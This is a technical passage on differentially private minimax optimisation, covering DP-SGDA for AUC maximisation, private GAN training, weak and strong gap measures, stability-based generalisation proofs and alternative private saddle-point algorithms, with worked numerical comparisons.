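The two gradient bounds differ in AUC maximisation. Suppose that half the records are positive, that the scores and the scalars a and b lie between 0 and 1, and that y lies between −1 and 1. Since y is a single number, the gradient in y has length at most 1.5. The gradient in x can be three times as long as the gradient of the score with respect to the network's weights. If the score's gradient has length 10, G_x is about 30. The following choices give the same privacy guarantee, with noise in arbitrary units.

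| Rule | Share of budget for y | Noise in x | Noise in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same noise for both | 0.25% | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Half the budget each | 50% | 42.4 | 2.1 |
| A small share for y | 5% | 30.8 | 6.7 |

Kang and colleagues use the same noise level for both variables. Yang and colleagues argue for separate levels, and their proof gives each variable half of the privacy budget. This split reduces the noise in y by a factor of 14 here, but raises the noise in x by 41%. Giving y 5% of the budget reduces its noise by a factor of 4.5 and raises the noise in x by less than 3%. The best split depends on how strongly errors in y affect the next update of x, which varies by problem.

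### Private generative adversarial networks

Researchers trained private generative adversarial networks (GANs) with this method before there was a theory of its accuracy. They wanted to release a generator trained on confidential records so that others could produce as much synthetic data as they liked.

With x for the generator's weights and y for the discriminator's, the original GAN problem is to minimise over x and maximise over y

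E[log D(u)] + E[log(1 − D(G(w)))],

where D is the discriminator, G is the generator, u is a real record and w is random input. Only the first term contains real records, and it does not involve the generator. The generator's gradient therefore depends on the confidential data only through the discriminator's weights. If the discriminator's training is private, every update of the generator is post-processing and needs no noise of its own. The discriminator can have the entire privacy budget. The AUC loss has no such separation, because each record's loss involves both x and y.

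Zhang, Ji and Wang (2018), in *Differentially Private Releasing via Deep Generative Model (Technical Report)*, chose this design for a second reason as well. Discriminators tend to have simpler architectures and fewer weights than generators, which makes it easier to calculate the privacy loss tightly. Their basic algorithm clips each record's gradient and adds Gaussian noise. It often produced unrealistic images, converged more slowly than an ordinary GAN, and sometimes diverged. They improved it in three ways:

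- They clipped groups of parameters separately. The gradients of bias terms are much smaller than those of other weights, and giving the biases their own limit almost doubled the number of steps that the budget allowed.
- They adjusted the clipping limits during training as the gradients changed in size.
- They started from a network already trained on a small amount of public data, which saved the budget for later steps.

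Xie, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Differentially Private Generative Adversarial Network*, limited the discriminator's weights instead of its gradients. After every step, their algorithm clips each weight to a fixed range, such as −0.01 to 0.01, which they prove also bounds the gradient. The noise is proportional to this bound, which grows in proportion to the number of weights between hidden layers. For a million such weights and activation functions with slopes and values of at most 1, the bound is 20,000. They tested the method on handwritten digits and on the diagnosis codes of 46,520 intensive-care patients. In both cases, the synthetic data became less faithful as the noise increased.

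That paper's noise formula counts only the discriminator steps within one generator update, but its experiment on digits made 500,000 generator updates. By the same formula, covering the whole run would take about 700 times as much noise. Even for a single update, the experiment's settings give noise of only 0.016/ε times the gradient bound. The moments bound behind the formula, as Zhang, Ji and Wang state it, requires noise at least as large as the gradient bound. If the reported values of ε, from 0.72 to 11.5, come from this formula, they are not valid guarantees for the released generator.

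Xu, Ren and colleagues (2019) followed with *GANobfuscator*, which also adds noise to the gradients during training and prunes gradients to make training more stable. None of these papers bounds the error that the noise causes, as Yang and colleagues note for the two 2018 papers and Kang and colleagues note for *GANobfuscator*. Such a bound would have been hard to prove, because the loss of a GAN with deep networks is generally neither convex in x nor concave in y.

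Later designs changed where the noise is added. According to the survey *Privacy-Preserving Generative Models* (2025), adding noise to the discriminator's gradient is still the most common approach, but some methods add it to the discriminator's loss or output instead. Another method, GS-WGAN, trains the discriminator without noise and never releases the discriminator. The generator learns from the discriminator only through a gradient that describes how each synthetic image should change, and GS-WGAN clips this gradient and adds noise to it. For a 28 by 28 greyscale image, the gradient has 784 coordinates, far fewer than the number of weights in a typical discriminator, so the noise vector is much shorter.

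### How private GANs compare with newer methods

*DPImageBench* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve private image generators on seven datasets by training classifiers on the synthetic images and measuring their accuracy on real ones. Many earlier papers had picked the classifier that did best on the confidential test set, which breaks the privacy guarantee and inflates the scores. *DPImageBench* instead picked it using noisy scores on a separate validation set. The table shows some of the accuracies, in per cent. MNIST contains handwritten digits, Camelyon medical images in two classes, and CIFAR-10 colour photographs in ten classes.

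| Method | Type | Public pretraining | MNIST, ε = 1 | Camelyon, ε = 1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-GAN | GAN | No | 92.4 | 83.2 | 30.5 |
| GS-WGAN | GAN | No | 72.4 | 52.1 | 21.3 |
| DPDM | Diffusion | No | 89.2 | 80.6 | 36.8 |
| DP-FETA | Diffusion | No | 95.6 | 77.3 | 43.3 |
| PrivImage | Diffusion | Yes | 94.0 | 82.8 | 78.4 |
| Private Evolution | Pretrained model, no further training | Yes | 27.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 |

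DP-GAN, which adds noise to the discriminator's gradients, remains competitive on the digits and the medical images but is far behind the best methods on CIFAR-10. Most of that difference comes from public data. The diffusion models without pretraining are 6 to 13 percentage points ahead of DP-GAN, while PrivImage, which pretrains on public data, is 48 points ahead. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images step by step, and their training minimises a single loss, so they can use DP-SGD, the one-variable counterpart of DP-SGDA. GS-WGAN does worse than DP-GAN on all three datasets despite its shorter noise vector.

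Private Evolution generates images with a public model and never trains on the confidential data. It counts how many confidential images have each synthetic image as their closest match, adds noise to the counts, and uses the model to generate variations on the images with the highest counts. After several rounds, the synthetic images resemble the confidential ones, provided that the public model can produce such images. Gonzalez, Fanti and Ramdas (2025) report in *Private Evolution Converges* that the method is competitive for images and text but less successful for tables. They also prove an error bound for a close variant, something the early GAN papers lacked. However, the bound shrinks like (nε)^(−1/d), where d is here the dimension of the data. For images of 784 pixels, ten times as many records reduce this factor by only 0.3%.

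For tables, the strongest private methods have mostly used marginals rather than neural networks. Marginals are counts of how often each combination of values occurs in a small group of columns. The methods select these groups, add noise to the counts, and fit a distribution that matches them. The survey *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025; journal version July 2026) finds that marginal-based methods still dominate. The survey *Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) describes a benchmark of twelve methods in which they outperformed every GAN.

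That ranking may depend on the choice of test data. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) finds that marginal-based graphical models have an advantage mainly on tables with sparsely correlated columns, and that neural networks are competitive on densely correlated tables. However, the paper's proposed network, MargNet, learns by fitting marginals, so unlike a GAN it has no discriminator and no minimax problem to solve.

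## Convex-concave losses: measures of error and the guarantee for DP-SGDA

DP-SGDA's output is random because it depends on the records, the batches and the noise. The gap used in the averaging proof measures the error of one pair (x, y), so a guarantee for DP-SGDA has to average over possible outputs. There are two ways to take this average, and an algorithm can have zero error under one and the largest possible error under the other.

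### Three measures of error

Write (x̂, ŷ) for the output, F for the population loss and E for the average over datasets, batches and noise. The theory uses three measures:

- The strong gap is E[max over y of F(x̂, y) − min over x of F(x, ŷ)].
- The weak gap is max over y of E[F(x̂, y)] − min over x of E[F(x, ŷ)].
- The excess primal risk is E[Φ(x̂)] − min over x of Φ(x), where Φ is the value function.

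In the strong gap, the opponent chooses the best response after seeing the output, while in the weak gap the opponent commits to one response in advance. Committing in advance never helps the opponent, so the weak gap is at most the strong gap. The excess primal risk is also at most the strong gap, because the minimum over x of F(x, ŷ) is never larger than the minimum of Φ.

*Differentially Private Algorithms for the Stochastic Saddle Point Problem with Optimal Rates* (Bassily, Guzmán and Menart, 2023) gives an example in which the weak and strong gaps differ as much as they can. The loss is xy, both variables lie between −1 and 1, and each record is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The algorithm sets x̂ to the more common value in the first half of the dataset and ŷ to the more common value in the second half, so x̂ and ŷ are independent fair coin flips. For any x and y chosen in advance,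 x̂y and xŷ both average to zero, so the weak gap is 0. An opponent who sees the output can choose y = x̂ and x = −ŷ, which gives losses of 1 and −1 and a strong gap of 2. This is the largest possible gap, because xy lies between −1 and 1. The excess primal risk is 1, since Φ(x) = |x|.

The loss does not depend on the records, so there is no overfitting. The weak gap is zero because the outputs average to the saddle point (0, 0), even though every output is at a corner of the square.

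Privacy noise can have the same effect. On a bilinear loss, the weak gap depends only on the mean of the output, so adding mean-zero noise of any size to the exact saddle point leaves the weak gap at zero, provided the noisy point stays inside the domain.

The strong gap can exceed the weak gap by this much only if the output is widely scattered. Bassily and colleagues prove that the difference is at most Gτ, where τ is the output's root-mean-square distance from its mean and G is an upper bound on the length of the gradient of F in both variables together. In the coin-flip example, G and τ are both √2, so the bound is 2.

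### Which measure a problem needs

The strong gap suits problems in which both x̂ and ŷ matter and each faces an opponent who can adapt. In a zero-sum game, it bounds the average amount that either player could gain by changing strategy alone, so a small strong gap means an approximate Nash equilibrium. The weak gap has no such general interpretation. Because it is not an average of errors over runs, a small weak gap does not imply that a typical run is good.

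Many machine-learning problems use only x̂. In AUC maximisation, y is an auxiliary number that isn't part of the deployed model. In distributionally robust optimisation, the goal is a model that performs well under the worst-case weighting. The excess primal risk is the natural measure for both.

Yang and colleagues name two cases where the weak gap is enough. One is learning a policy for a Markov decision process. The other is a loss that is strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y, both with constant μ. If the opponent simply plays the saddle point (x*, y*), the strong curvature gives

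weak gap ≥ (μ/2) E[‖x̂ − x*‖² + ‖ŷ − y*‖²].

A small weak gap then means that the output is close to the saddle point on average. An algorithm that chose a corner of the square by coin flips would have a weak gap of at least μ.

The usual argument for bounding excess risk in ordinary minimisation does not work for the excess primal risk. There, an x̂ with nearly the lowest possible training loss has low excess risk if its population loss is close to its training loss, because the lowest training loss is, on average, no higher than the lowest population loss. Maximising over y breaks that relation. An example is the loss yz, with y between −1 and 1 and z equal to −1 or 1 with equal probability. Its value function is zero on the population, but on 100 records it is the absolute value of the mean of z, which averages about 0.08.

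The minimum of the empirical value function can therefore lie above the true minimum. An x̂ can reach that empirical minimum, have the same value on the population, and still be far from the best choice. Ozdaglar, Pattathil and colleagues (2022) show this with simple examples in *What is a Good Metric to Study Generalization of Minimax Learners?* and recommend the excess primal risk instead, which they call the "primal gap". The shortcut remains valid if y can respond to each record separately, as in adversarial training, because the problem is then ordinary minimisation of a worst-case loss.

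### The theorem

Yang and colleagues assume a convex-concave loss with bounded gradients, and bounded sets for x and y. They run DP-SGDA with the same constant step size for both variables and release the average of the iterates. Its weak gap on the population loss is then

O(1/√n + √(d log(1/δ))/(nε)).

The rate is the same with and without smoothness, but non-smooth losses need many more steps.

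| Loss | Steps T | Step size η, up to constants | Batch size, ε ≤ 1 | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | n | 1/max(√n, √(d log(1/δ))/ε) | √(nε)/2 | about n^(3/2) |
| Non-smooth | n² | the same, divided by n | 1 | n² |

The authors' summary lists n^(5/2) gradient evaluations for non-smooth losses, but their batch-size formula gives batches of one record when T = n², so n² evaluations should be enough. With 50,000 records, n^(3/2) is 11 million, n² is 2.5 billion and n^(5/2) is 560 billion.

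The term 1/√n is the error that comes from having only n records, and SGDA without privacy has it too. The other term is the error added by privacy. For 50,000 records, ε = 1 and δ = 1/n², the first term is 0.0045 and, with 10,000 dimensions, the privacy term is 0.0093. The two are equal at about 2,300 dimensions, and below that privacy does not change the order of the error. Doubling the number of records halves the privacy term but reduces the 1/√n term by only 29%.

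The proof splits the population weak gap into an optimisation error and a generalisation error. The optimisation error is the weak gap on the empirical loss, which measures how well the algorithm solved the empirical problem. The generalisation error is the difference between the population and empirical weak gaps.

### Optimisation error

The bound on the optimisation error follows the four steps of the averaging proof. With D_x and D_y for the greatest lengths of x and y, it is

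η(G_x² + G_y²)/2 + (D_x² + D_y²)/(ηT) + (D_xG_x + D_yG_y)/√(mT) + ηd(σ_x² + σ_y²).

The first two terms also appear with exact gradients, because long steps overshoot and short ones may not get far enough from the starting point. The third term comes from the random batches, and the fourth from the privacy noise.

The privacy noise enters only through its average squared length, dσ². Its direction is independent of the current iterate, and in the weak gap it is also independent of the opponent's response, so the cross terms average to zero. With the noise level from the privacy theorem, the fourth term becomes

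ηT · G²d log(1/δ)/(nε)²,

up to a constant. For a fixed step size, this grows in proportion to the number of steps.

### Generalisation error and stability

An algorithm that barely reacts to any single record cannot fit the quirks of its dataset closely. Algorithmic stability makes this idea precise. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems*, developed the version that the proof uses. Write x̂(S) and ŷ(S) for the output on dataset S. An algorithm is γ-weakly stable if, for all neighbours S and S′ and every record z,

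max over y of E[f(x̂(S), y; z) − f(x̂(S′), y; z)] + max over x of E[f(x, ŷ(S); z) − f(x, ŷ(S′); z)] ≤ γ.

Here E averages only over the algorithm's randomness. Lei and colleagues prove that the weak generalisation error of such an algorithm is at most γ. The argument below is for x̂, and the one for ŷ is the same.

1. Fix y, and let S′ be the dataset S with record zᵢ replaced by a fresh record z′.
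2. The average training loss of x̂(S) on zᵢ equals the average loss of x̂(S′) on z′, because in both cases the model meets a record from its own training set.
3. The average population loss of x̂(S) is its average loss on z′, which it has never seen.
4. Both quantities are now losses on z′, and the two models come from datasets that differ in one record. Stability bounds the difference.

Step 1 works because the weak gap uses one y for all datasets. In the strong gap, the best y changes with x̂, so the proof must bound how far it moves. Lei and colleagues do this for losses that are strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y, where the generalisation error is at most a multiple of κγ. Ozdaglar and colleagues do it for smooth losses without strong curvature, but their bound is proportional to √γ, which is much larger than γ when γ is small.

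To show that DP-SGDA is stable, Yang and colleagues compare a run on S with a run on S′, using the same batch indices and noise vectors for both. The runs can share this randomness because weak stability compares averages, which do not depend on how the randomness of the two runs is related. The noise added at each step then cancels from the difference between the runs. Privacy noise therefore increases the optimisation error but not the bound on the generalisation error.

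Differential privacy by itself also implies some stability, but far too little to be useful. With ε = 1, it limits the change in the average loss to about 1.7 times the range of the loss, which is trivial because the change can never exceed the range.

The two runs drift apart for two reasons. First, batches that contain the differing record push the runs in different directions. Second, even a step on shared records can increase the distance between the runs. On a smooth convex-concave loss, such a step can multiply the squared distance by up to 1 + L²η². The loss xy attains this limit, since two runs on it spiral away from each other just as each spirals away from the saddle point. In contrast, small gradient descent steps on the same smooth convex function never move two runs further apart.

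Over T steps, this growth can reach a factor of exp(L²Tη²). With η = 0.1/L and 50,000 steps, that is more than 10²⁰⁰. The step size must therefore be at most of order 1/(L√T), which keeps the factor bounded. Lei and colleagues point out that an earlier analysis of gradient descent-ascent gave bounds that grow exponentially with the number of steps, and so no useful guarantee for convex-concave losses. With suitably small steps, the final distance between the runs is of order

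ηG(√(T/n) + T/n).

Without smoothness, the gradient can jump at a kink, so two runs that are almost equal can receive very different gradients from the same record. Every step can then add up to 4η²(G_x² + G_y²) to the squared distance, even if the batch does not contain the record that differs. The final distance is of order

ηG(√T + T/n).

Lei and colleagues also measured the distance directly. They ran SGDA for AUC maximisation on two public datasets, changed one record, and repeated the run with the same random choices. Over 25 repetitions, the average distance between the two models grew throughout training and was greater with larger step sizes.

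### Choosing the step size and the number of steps

The required values of η and T come from minimising the sum of the error terms. With D, G and L set to 1 and constants ignored, the optimisation error contains 1/(ηT) and the generalisation error contains ηT/n, so raising ηT reduces the first term and increases the second. Without privacy, their sum is smallest when ηT = √n, where both terms equal 1/√n.

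The number of steps depends on the remaining stability term. For a smooth loss, this term is η√(T/n) and must be at most 1/√n, which requires T ≥ n when η = √n/T. For a non-smooth loss, the term is η√T, and the same substitution gives T ≥ n². The extra steps only divide the same total movement into smaller pieces, so that kinks in the loss separate the two runs less.

Privacy adds the noise term, which is also proportional to ηT. Balancing this term against 1/(ηT) gives ηT = nε/√(d log(1/δ)), which the algorithm should use whenever it is smaller than √n. The bound is then of order 1/(ηT), which is the rate in the theorem. When the dimension is high, a private run should therefore use a smaller total step size ηT than a non-private one.

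The following table shows the terms for 50,000 steps on 50,000 records with d = 10,000, ε = 1 and δ = 1/n². It leaves out the batch term, which is the smallest.

| Step size η | Starting distance, 1/(ηT) | Step length, η | Privacy noise | Stability, η√(T/n) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0045 (best order without privacy) | 0.0045 | 0.0045 | 0.0194 | 0.0045 | 0.033 |
| 0.0021 (from the theorem) | 0.0093 | 0.0021 | 0.0093 | 0.0021 | 0.023 |
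| 0.0010 | 0.0200 | 0.0010 | 0.0043 | 0.0010 | 0.026 |

Some trade-off between stability and accuracy is unavoidable. Bassily and colleagues prove that if replacing one record moves an algorithm's output by at most γ on average, then its empirical error is at least of order D²G/(γn) on some dataset and loss. Their proof requires γ to be at least D/√min(n, d). For smooth losses, non-private SGDA has γ and optimisation error both of order 1/√n. When d is at least n, no equally stable algorithm can have an optimisation error of smaller order.

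### From the weak gap to the excess primal risk

AUC maximisation with a linear scorer has a convex-concave loss, but it needs a bound on the excess primal risk, which the theorem does not directly give. When the loss is strongly concave in y, the best response ŷ(x) moves at most κ times as far as x does, so letting y adapt to x increases the generalisation error by a factor of only about κ. Lei and colleagues use this to prove that SGDA without privacy has an excess primal risk of order κ/√n on smooth losses that are convex in x and strongly concave in y.

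Their argument extends to DP-SGDA. Because the opponent can now respond to the noise, the optimisation error gains a term of order Dσ√d/√T. Substituting the noise level gives DG√(d log(1/δ))/(nε), which has the same order as the privacy term already in the bound. The excess primal risk is then of order

κ/√n + √(d log(1/δ))/(nε).

For AUC with one positive record in a hundred, κ is at least 100 under both papers' smoothness assumption, so the first term is at least 100 times as large as in the weak-gap theorem. With 50,000 records, this term is 0.45, which is too large to be useful for a measure that ranges from 0 to 1. The weak-gap guarantee looks much better, but nobody who deploys the classifier would observe the weak gap.

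### Why the rate is optimal

Convex minimisation is the special case of a minimax problem in which y has no effect, and in that case all three measures reduce to E[F(x̂)] − min over x of F(x). Earlier work proved that no private algorithm can guarantee an error below order 1/√n + √d/(nε) for every convex loss, up to logarithmic factors. The same limit must therefore hold for minimax problems, just as the 1/√T limit for noisy gradients carries over from convex minimisation.

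The loss −x·z, with x in the unit ball, shows where the privacy term comes from. The best x points in the direction of the average record, so a good solution reveals that direction, and releasing the average of n records in d dimensions privately adds an error of order √d/(nε).

The upper bound matches this limit, so in the worst case adding a maximising variable to a convex problem does not worsen the error rate achievable under differential privacy. *Optimal Algorithms for Differentially Private Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities and Saddle-Point Problems* (Boob and Guzmán, 2021) had already obtained this rate for smooth losses with noisy versions of the extragradient and proximal-point methods, and had proved a lower bound for the weak gap itself. Yang and colleagues showed that DP-SGDA, a simpler algorithm, achieves the same rate without requiring smoothness.

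Optimality here refers to the weak gap. Without strong curvature, the stability argument gives DP-SGDA a much weaker guarantee for the strong gap, because a bound proportional to √γ shrinks only as n^(−1/4) when γ is of order 1/√n. Bassily and colleagues reach nearly the optimal rate for the strong gap with a different algorithm, which repeatedly solves modified versions of the problem.

### Strong curvature in both variables

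Kang and colleagues study losses that are strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y, and prove bounds that hold with high probability instead of on average. This matters in practice because a hospital that trains one model on its own data cares about the error on that run, not the average error over hypothetical datasets. Their full-batch algorithm, DP-GDA, shrinks the step size as 1/(μt). They bound all three measures, including the strong gap.

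| | DP-SGDA, smooth loss | DP-SGDA, non-smooth loss | DP-GDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Yang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
| Shape of the loss | Convex-concave | Convex-concave | Strongly convex in x, strongly concave in y |
| Bounded gradients and domain | Required | Required | Required |
| Smoothness | Required | Not required | Required |
| Bounded loss values | Not required | Not required | Required |
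| Steps | n | n² | n^(2/3) |
| Gradient evaluations | n^(3/2) | n² | n^(5/3) |
| Measure | Weak gap, on average | Weak gap, on average | Strong gap, with high probability |
| Rate, without logarithms | 1/√n + √d/(nε) | 1/√n + √d/(nε) | d^(1/4)/√(nε) + d^(3/4)/(nε^(3/2)) + n^(−2/3) |

Strong curvature normally makes a problem easier. Without privacy, Lei and colleagues obtain a weak gap of order log(n)/(μn) for smooth losses with strong curvature, far below 1/√n. The rate of Kang and colleagues does not show this improvement. For 50,000 records, 10,000 dimensions and ε = 1, its three terms add up to 0.065, while the general convex-concave rate gives 0.0065. The stricter measure explains only part of the difference. Bassily and colleagues report that the optimal average strong gap for smooth losses with strong curvature and a constant condition number is of order 1/(μn) + d/(μn²ε²), which another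 private algorithm attains. With μ = 1, this is 0.000024.

Kang and colleagues attribute their rate to the injected noise rather than to their method of proof, and their stability bound contains the length of the noise vectors. But in Yang and colleagues' proof, the noise cancels because both hypothetical runs share it, and that step does not depend on averaging over the noise. A sharper analysis of the same algorithm may therefore be possible.

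In the high-probability statement, the probability of failure cannot be set below exp(−d/8), which is negligible for 100 dimensions but 29% for ten. The bound on the excess primal risk compares Φ(x̂) with the smallest value of Φ multiplied by a factor greater than one, so it gives the stated rate only if that smallest value is close to zero. The strong-gap bound has no such factor, and since the excess primal risk never exceeds the strong gap, it provides the better guarantee for both measures.

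## Other private algorithms for convex-concave problems

DP-SGDA achieves the optimal order of weak gap, but it needs n^(3/2) gradient evaluations on smooth losses, and its guarantee for the strong gap is much weaker. Other private algorithms improve on one or both, mostly by adding the noise somewhere else. They still require bounded gradients and a bounded domain. As before, G bounds the norm of a record's gradient in both variables together, D is the diameter of the domain, and the running example has 50,000 records, 10,000 dimensions, ε = 1 and δ = 1/n². In units of GD, the optimal rate for this example has a sampling term of 1/√n = 0.0045 and a privacy term of √(d log(1/δ))/(nε) = 0.0093.

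### Saddle points as variational inequalities

Boob and Guzmán treat minimax problems as a case of a more general problem. Write w for the pair (x, y) and g(w) for the vector (∇x F, −∇y F). A variational inequality asks for a point w* in the domain such that

g(w*)·(w − w*) ≥ 0 for every w in the domain.

In the interior of the domain, this means g(w*) = 0, so both gradients are zero. On the boundary, the gradient can be non-zero as long as the gradient step points directly out of the domain. For example, minimising the loss x over the interval from −1 to 1 gives x = −1, where the gradient is 1.

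The counterpart of convexity is monotonicity, which means that (g(v) − g(w))·(v − w) ≥ 0 for all v and w. Every convex-concave loss has a monotone g. For the loss xy, the left side is always zero. If the loss is strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y, the left side is at least μ‖v − w‖². Variational inequalities also cover some games with more than two players, where g lists the gradient of each player's own loss.

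An exact solution of the variational inequality is a saddle point, but the usual error measures for approximate solutions of the two problems differ. The error of an output ŵ in the variational inequality is the maximum over w of g(w)·(ŵ − w), which never exceeds the gap and can be smaller. For example, with the loss x²/2, an output x̂ has an error of x̂²/4 and a gap of x̂²/2. Boob and Guzmán therefore prove separate bounds for the two problems.

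### Noise in every extragradient step

The noisy stochastic extragradient method adds Gaussian noise to both gradients in each extragradient step, using a new batch and new noise for the second gradient. It outputs the average of the trial points.

In the single-pass version, no record appears in more than one batch. Changing one record affects only one noisy gradient, so by parallel composition the whole run has the same ε as a single release. The noise doesn't grow with the number of steps, but the data run out quickly. The batch size is √(d log(1/δ))/ε, which makes the noise vector about three times as long as the longest possible gradient. In the running example, each batch has 465 records and the run ends after 53 steps.

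The strong gap of this version is of order GD times the square root of the privacy term, or 0.096GD in the example. The bound covers the strong gap because every batch is a fresh sample from the population, so the algorithm optimises the population loss directly and the proof needs no generalisation argument. However, the constants in the proof raise the bound by a factor of more than 20, which puts it above GD, the largest possible gap, so it gives no guarantee at this sample size.

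Bassily and colleagues consider a more extreme single-pass method, plain SGDA with batches of one record. Each person could add the noise to their own gradient before sending it, without having to trust whoever collects the data. The method attains the optimal rate for this setting, called local differential privacy. But the noise has to hide a whole gradient instead of one record's share of an average. For ε = 1, the strong gap is of order GD√(d log(1/δ)/n). With 10,000 dimensions, this falls below GD only with more than 216,000 records.

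The multi-pass extragradient method samples one record at a time, with replacement, and takes n² steps. It reaches the optimal weak gap if LD is at most of order G, where L is the smoothness constant. In the running example, it evaluates 5 billion gradients, adds to each a noise vector about 1,300 times as long as the longest gradient, and uses a step size of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ D/G.

The stability analysis determines the number of steps. A proximal-point step never moves two runs further apart, and an extragradient step approximates it with an error of order η². In the proof, this error includes the length of the noise vectors, so the steps must be tiny to keep the two runs close. In the corresponding proof for DP-SGDA, the shared noise cancels. Yang and colleagues obtain the same rate for DP-SGDA with far fewer gradients, so the guarantees show no benefit from the trial step. This fits the behaviour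 of extragradient on xy, where noise removes much of its advantage.

### Noise in the solution of each subproblem

Boob and Guzmán's other method, noisy inexact stochastic proximal point, leaves the gradients alone and adds noise to the solutions of small minimax problems. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Draw a batch of m records.
2. Take the average loss on this batch, add (λ/2)‖x − xₖ‖² − (λ/2)‖y − yₖ‖², and find an approximate saddle point with any suitable solver.
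3. Add Gaussian noise to that saddle point to get (xₖ₊₁, yₖ₊₁).

At the end, the algorithm averages the noisy iterates and projects the average onto the domain. The convergence proof relies on projecting only the average, not each iterate.

The noise level depends on how far the saddle point in step 2 can move when one record in the batch changes. Let w and w′ be the exact solutions for the two versions of the batch. Each satisfies its own variational inequality. Testing each inequality at the other solution, adding the two and using monotonicity gives

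λ‖w − w′‖² ≤ (2G/m)‖w − w′‖,

because the two batch gradients differ by at most 2G/m at any point. The saddle point therefore moves by at most 2G/(λm). Solving the subproblem only approximately raises the sensitivity to at most 4G/(λm). A larger λ reduces the noise, but it also holds the new iterate closer to the old one.

The subproblems are easy to solve. In the single-pass version λ is at least L, so the condition number is at most 2 and a good solver needs only about log n iterations. That version uses batches of n^(1/3) records and has a strong gap of order

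n^(−1/3) + √(d log(1/δ))/(n^(2/3)ε),

which is 0.37 in the example. The product of these two terms is exactly the privacy term. Their sum is therefore at least twice the square root of the privacy term, which means that, constants aside, this bound never beats the one for single-pass extragradient.

When the proximal method reuses data, it reaches the optimal weak gap with about n^(3/2) log n gradients. It needs fewer gradients than the extragradient method because the shared noise cancels from its stability bound and an exact step on a shared batch never moves two runs farther apart. DP-SGDA has the same guarantee on smooth losses, without an inner solver or the log n factor in the gradient count.

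### Noise only in the final answer

The sensitivity calculation for the proximal method doesn't depend on how the solver works, only on where the saddle point is. Zhang, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2022), in *Bring Your Own Algorithm for Optimal Differentially Private Stochastic Minimax Optimization*, use this to make any sufficiently accurate non-private solver private. If every record's loss is strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y, both with constant μ, then replacing one of the n records moves the exact empirical saddle point by at most 2G/(μn). The algorithm has two steps:

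1. Run the solver on the whole dataset until its output is within G/(μn) of the exact saddle point, with probability at least 1 − δ/8.
2. Add Gaussian noise once, with standard deviation 8G√(2 log(5/δ))/(μnε) in each coordinate, and release the result.

Changing one record moves the solver's output by at most 4G/(μn), by the triangle inequality. In the running example, the noise is 0.0011G/μ per coordinate, and the noise vector has length 0.11G/μ. The solver runs without noise, so it can take any number of steps without weakening the privacy guarantee.

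The solver must be accurate with high probability, not just on average, because a rare large error could expose a record. Most published guarantees bound only the average error, so the paper uses Markov's inequality to convert them into high-probability bounds. The average error must then be much smaller, of order δG²/(μn²), but a solver whose error shrinks geometrically needs only a factor of about log(n/δ) more gradients to reach it.

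The choice of solver determines the running time. Full-batch methods evaluate all n gradients at every step. Variance-reduced methods such as SVRG compute the full gradient only occasionally, at a reference point. Between these full computations, they use single-record gradients, correcting each with the same record's gradient at the reference point. The error of the corrected gradient goes to zero as the iterates and the reference point approach the solution. The following counts assume 50,000 records and equal condition numbers in x and y, and ignore constants and the factor log(n/δ), which is about 32.

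| Solver | Gradient evaluations | κ = 100 | κ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent-ascent, full batch | nκ² | 500 million | 50 billion |
| Extragradient, full batch | nκ | 5 million | 50 million |
| SVRG or SAGA | n + κ² | 60,000 | 1.05 million |
| Accelerated SVRG or SAGA | n + κ√n | 72,000 | 274,000 |
| Catalyst-based methods | n + √(nκ_xκ_y) + n^(3/4)√κ | 106,000 | 379,000 |

The Catalyst-based methods match the lower bound for solving such problems. Their advantage over accelerated SVRG appears when κ_x and κ_y are very different.

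The released pair has a strong gap of order

κ²G²(1/(μn) + d log(1/δ)/(μn²ε²)).

Apart from the factor κ², this is the optimal rate for losses with strong curvature. Zhang, Thekumparampil and colleagues leave open whether the dependence on the condition number can be improved. The question matters because at κ = 100 the factor is 10,000, which raises the bound in the running example from 0.0001 to about 1.1, in units of G²/μ. A variance-reduced solver easily handles κ = 100, but the noise that privacy requires makes the guarantee useless.

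Because this design adds noise to the output, it is private only if the loss has the assumed curvature and the solver reaches the required accuracy. DP-SGDA adds noise to bounded gradients instead, so it is private for any loss, convex or not, even if training diverges. An implementation of the output-noise method can check the accuracy, since a full gradient with norm below G/n guarantees that the point is close enough, but the curvature has to follow from the form of the loss. On a neural network, whose saddle point could jump when one record changes, the noise could be too small for the stated ε to hold.

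### Phases for losses without strong curvature

Adding the quadratic term (μ/2)‖x‖² − (μ/2)‖y‖², the same kind that helps the last iterate converge, also makes these methods usable on convex-concave losses. Adding it only once is inefficient, because a small μ requires a lot of noise and a large μ shifts the saddle point. For smooth convex minimisation, earlier work with this approach had an error of order 1/√n plus the privacy term raised to the power 2/3. In the running example, the privacy term raised to that power is 0.044, almost five times the privacy term itself.

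Zhang, Thekumparampil and colleagues instead work in about log n phases, adapting an earlier method for convex minimisation. In the earlier method, each phase uses its own part of the dataset, adds a quadratic term centred on the previous phase's output, solves the problem and adds noise. The constant μ doubles with each phase.

- Each phase has half the noise of the one before, since the noise is proportional to 1/μ.
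- The noise from one phase puts the centre of the next quadratic term in slightly the wrong place. The resulting error is about μ times the squared distance, so it also halves each time, even though μ doubles.
- The parts don't overlap, so by parallel composition the whole run has the same ε as one phase.

The errors form a geometric series dominated by the early phases, where μ is small enough not to shift the solution much. For smooth convex-concave losses, the algorithm reaches the optimal weak gap with a number of gradients proportional to n, both up to logarithmic factors. It was the first private minimax algorithm to reach this gap in near-linear time.

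### Why stability is not enough for the strong gap

If an algorithm's output moves by at most Δ when one record changes, its weak generalisation error is at most GΔ. For the strong gap, Ozdaglar and colleagues prove a bound proportional to √Δ for smooth losses, and Bassily and colleagues derive a bound of G√n Δ without assuming smoothness. One way to make even these bounds small is to make the algorithm more stable, for example by taking smaller or fewer steps.

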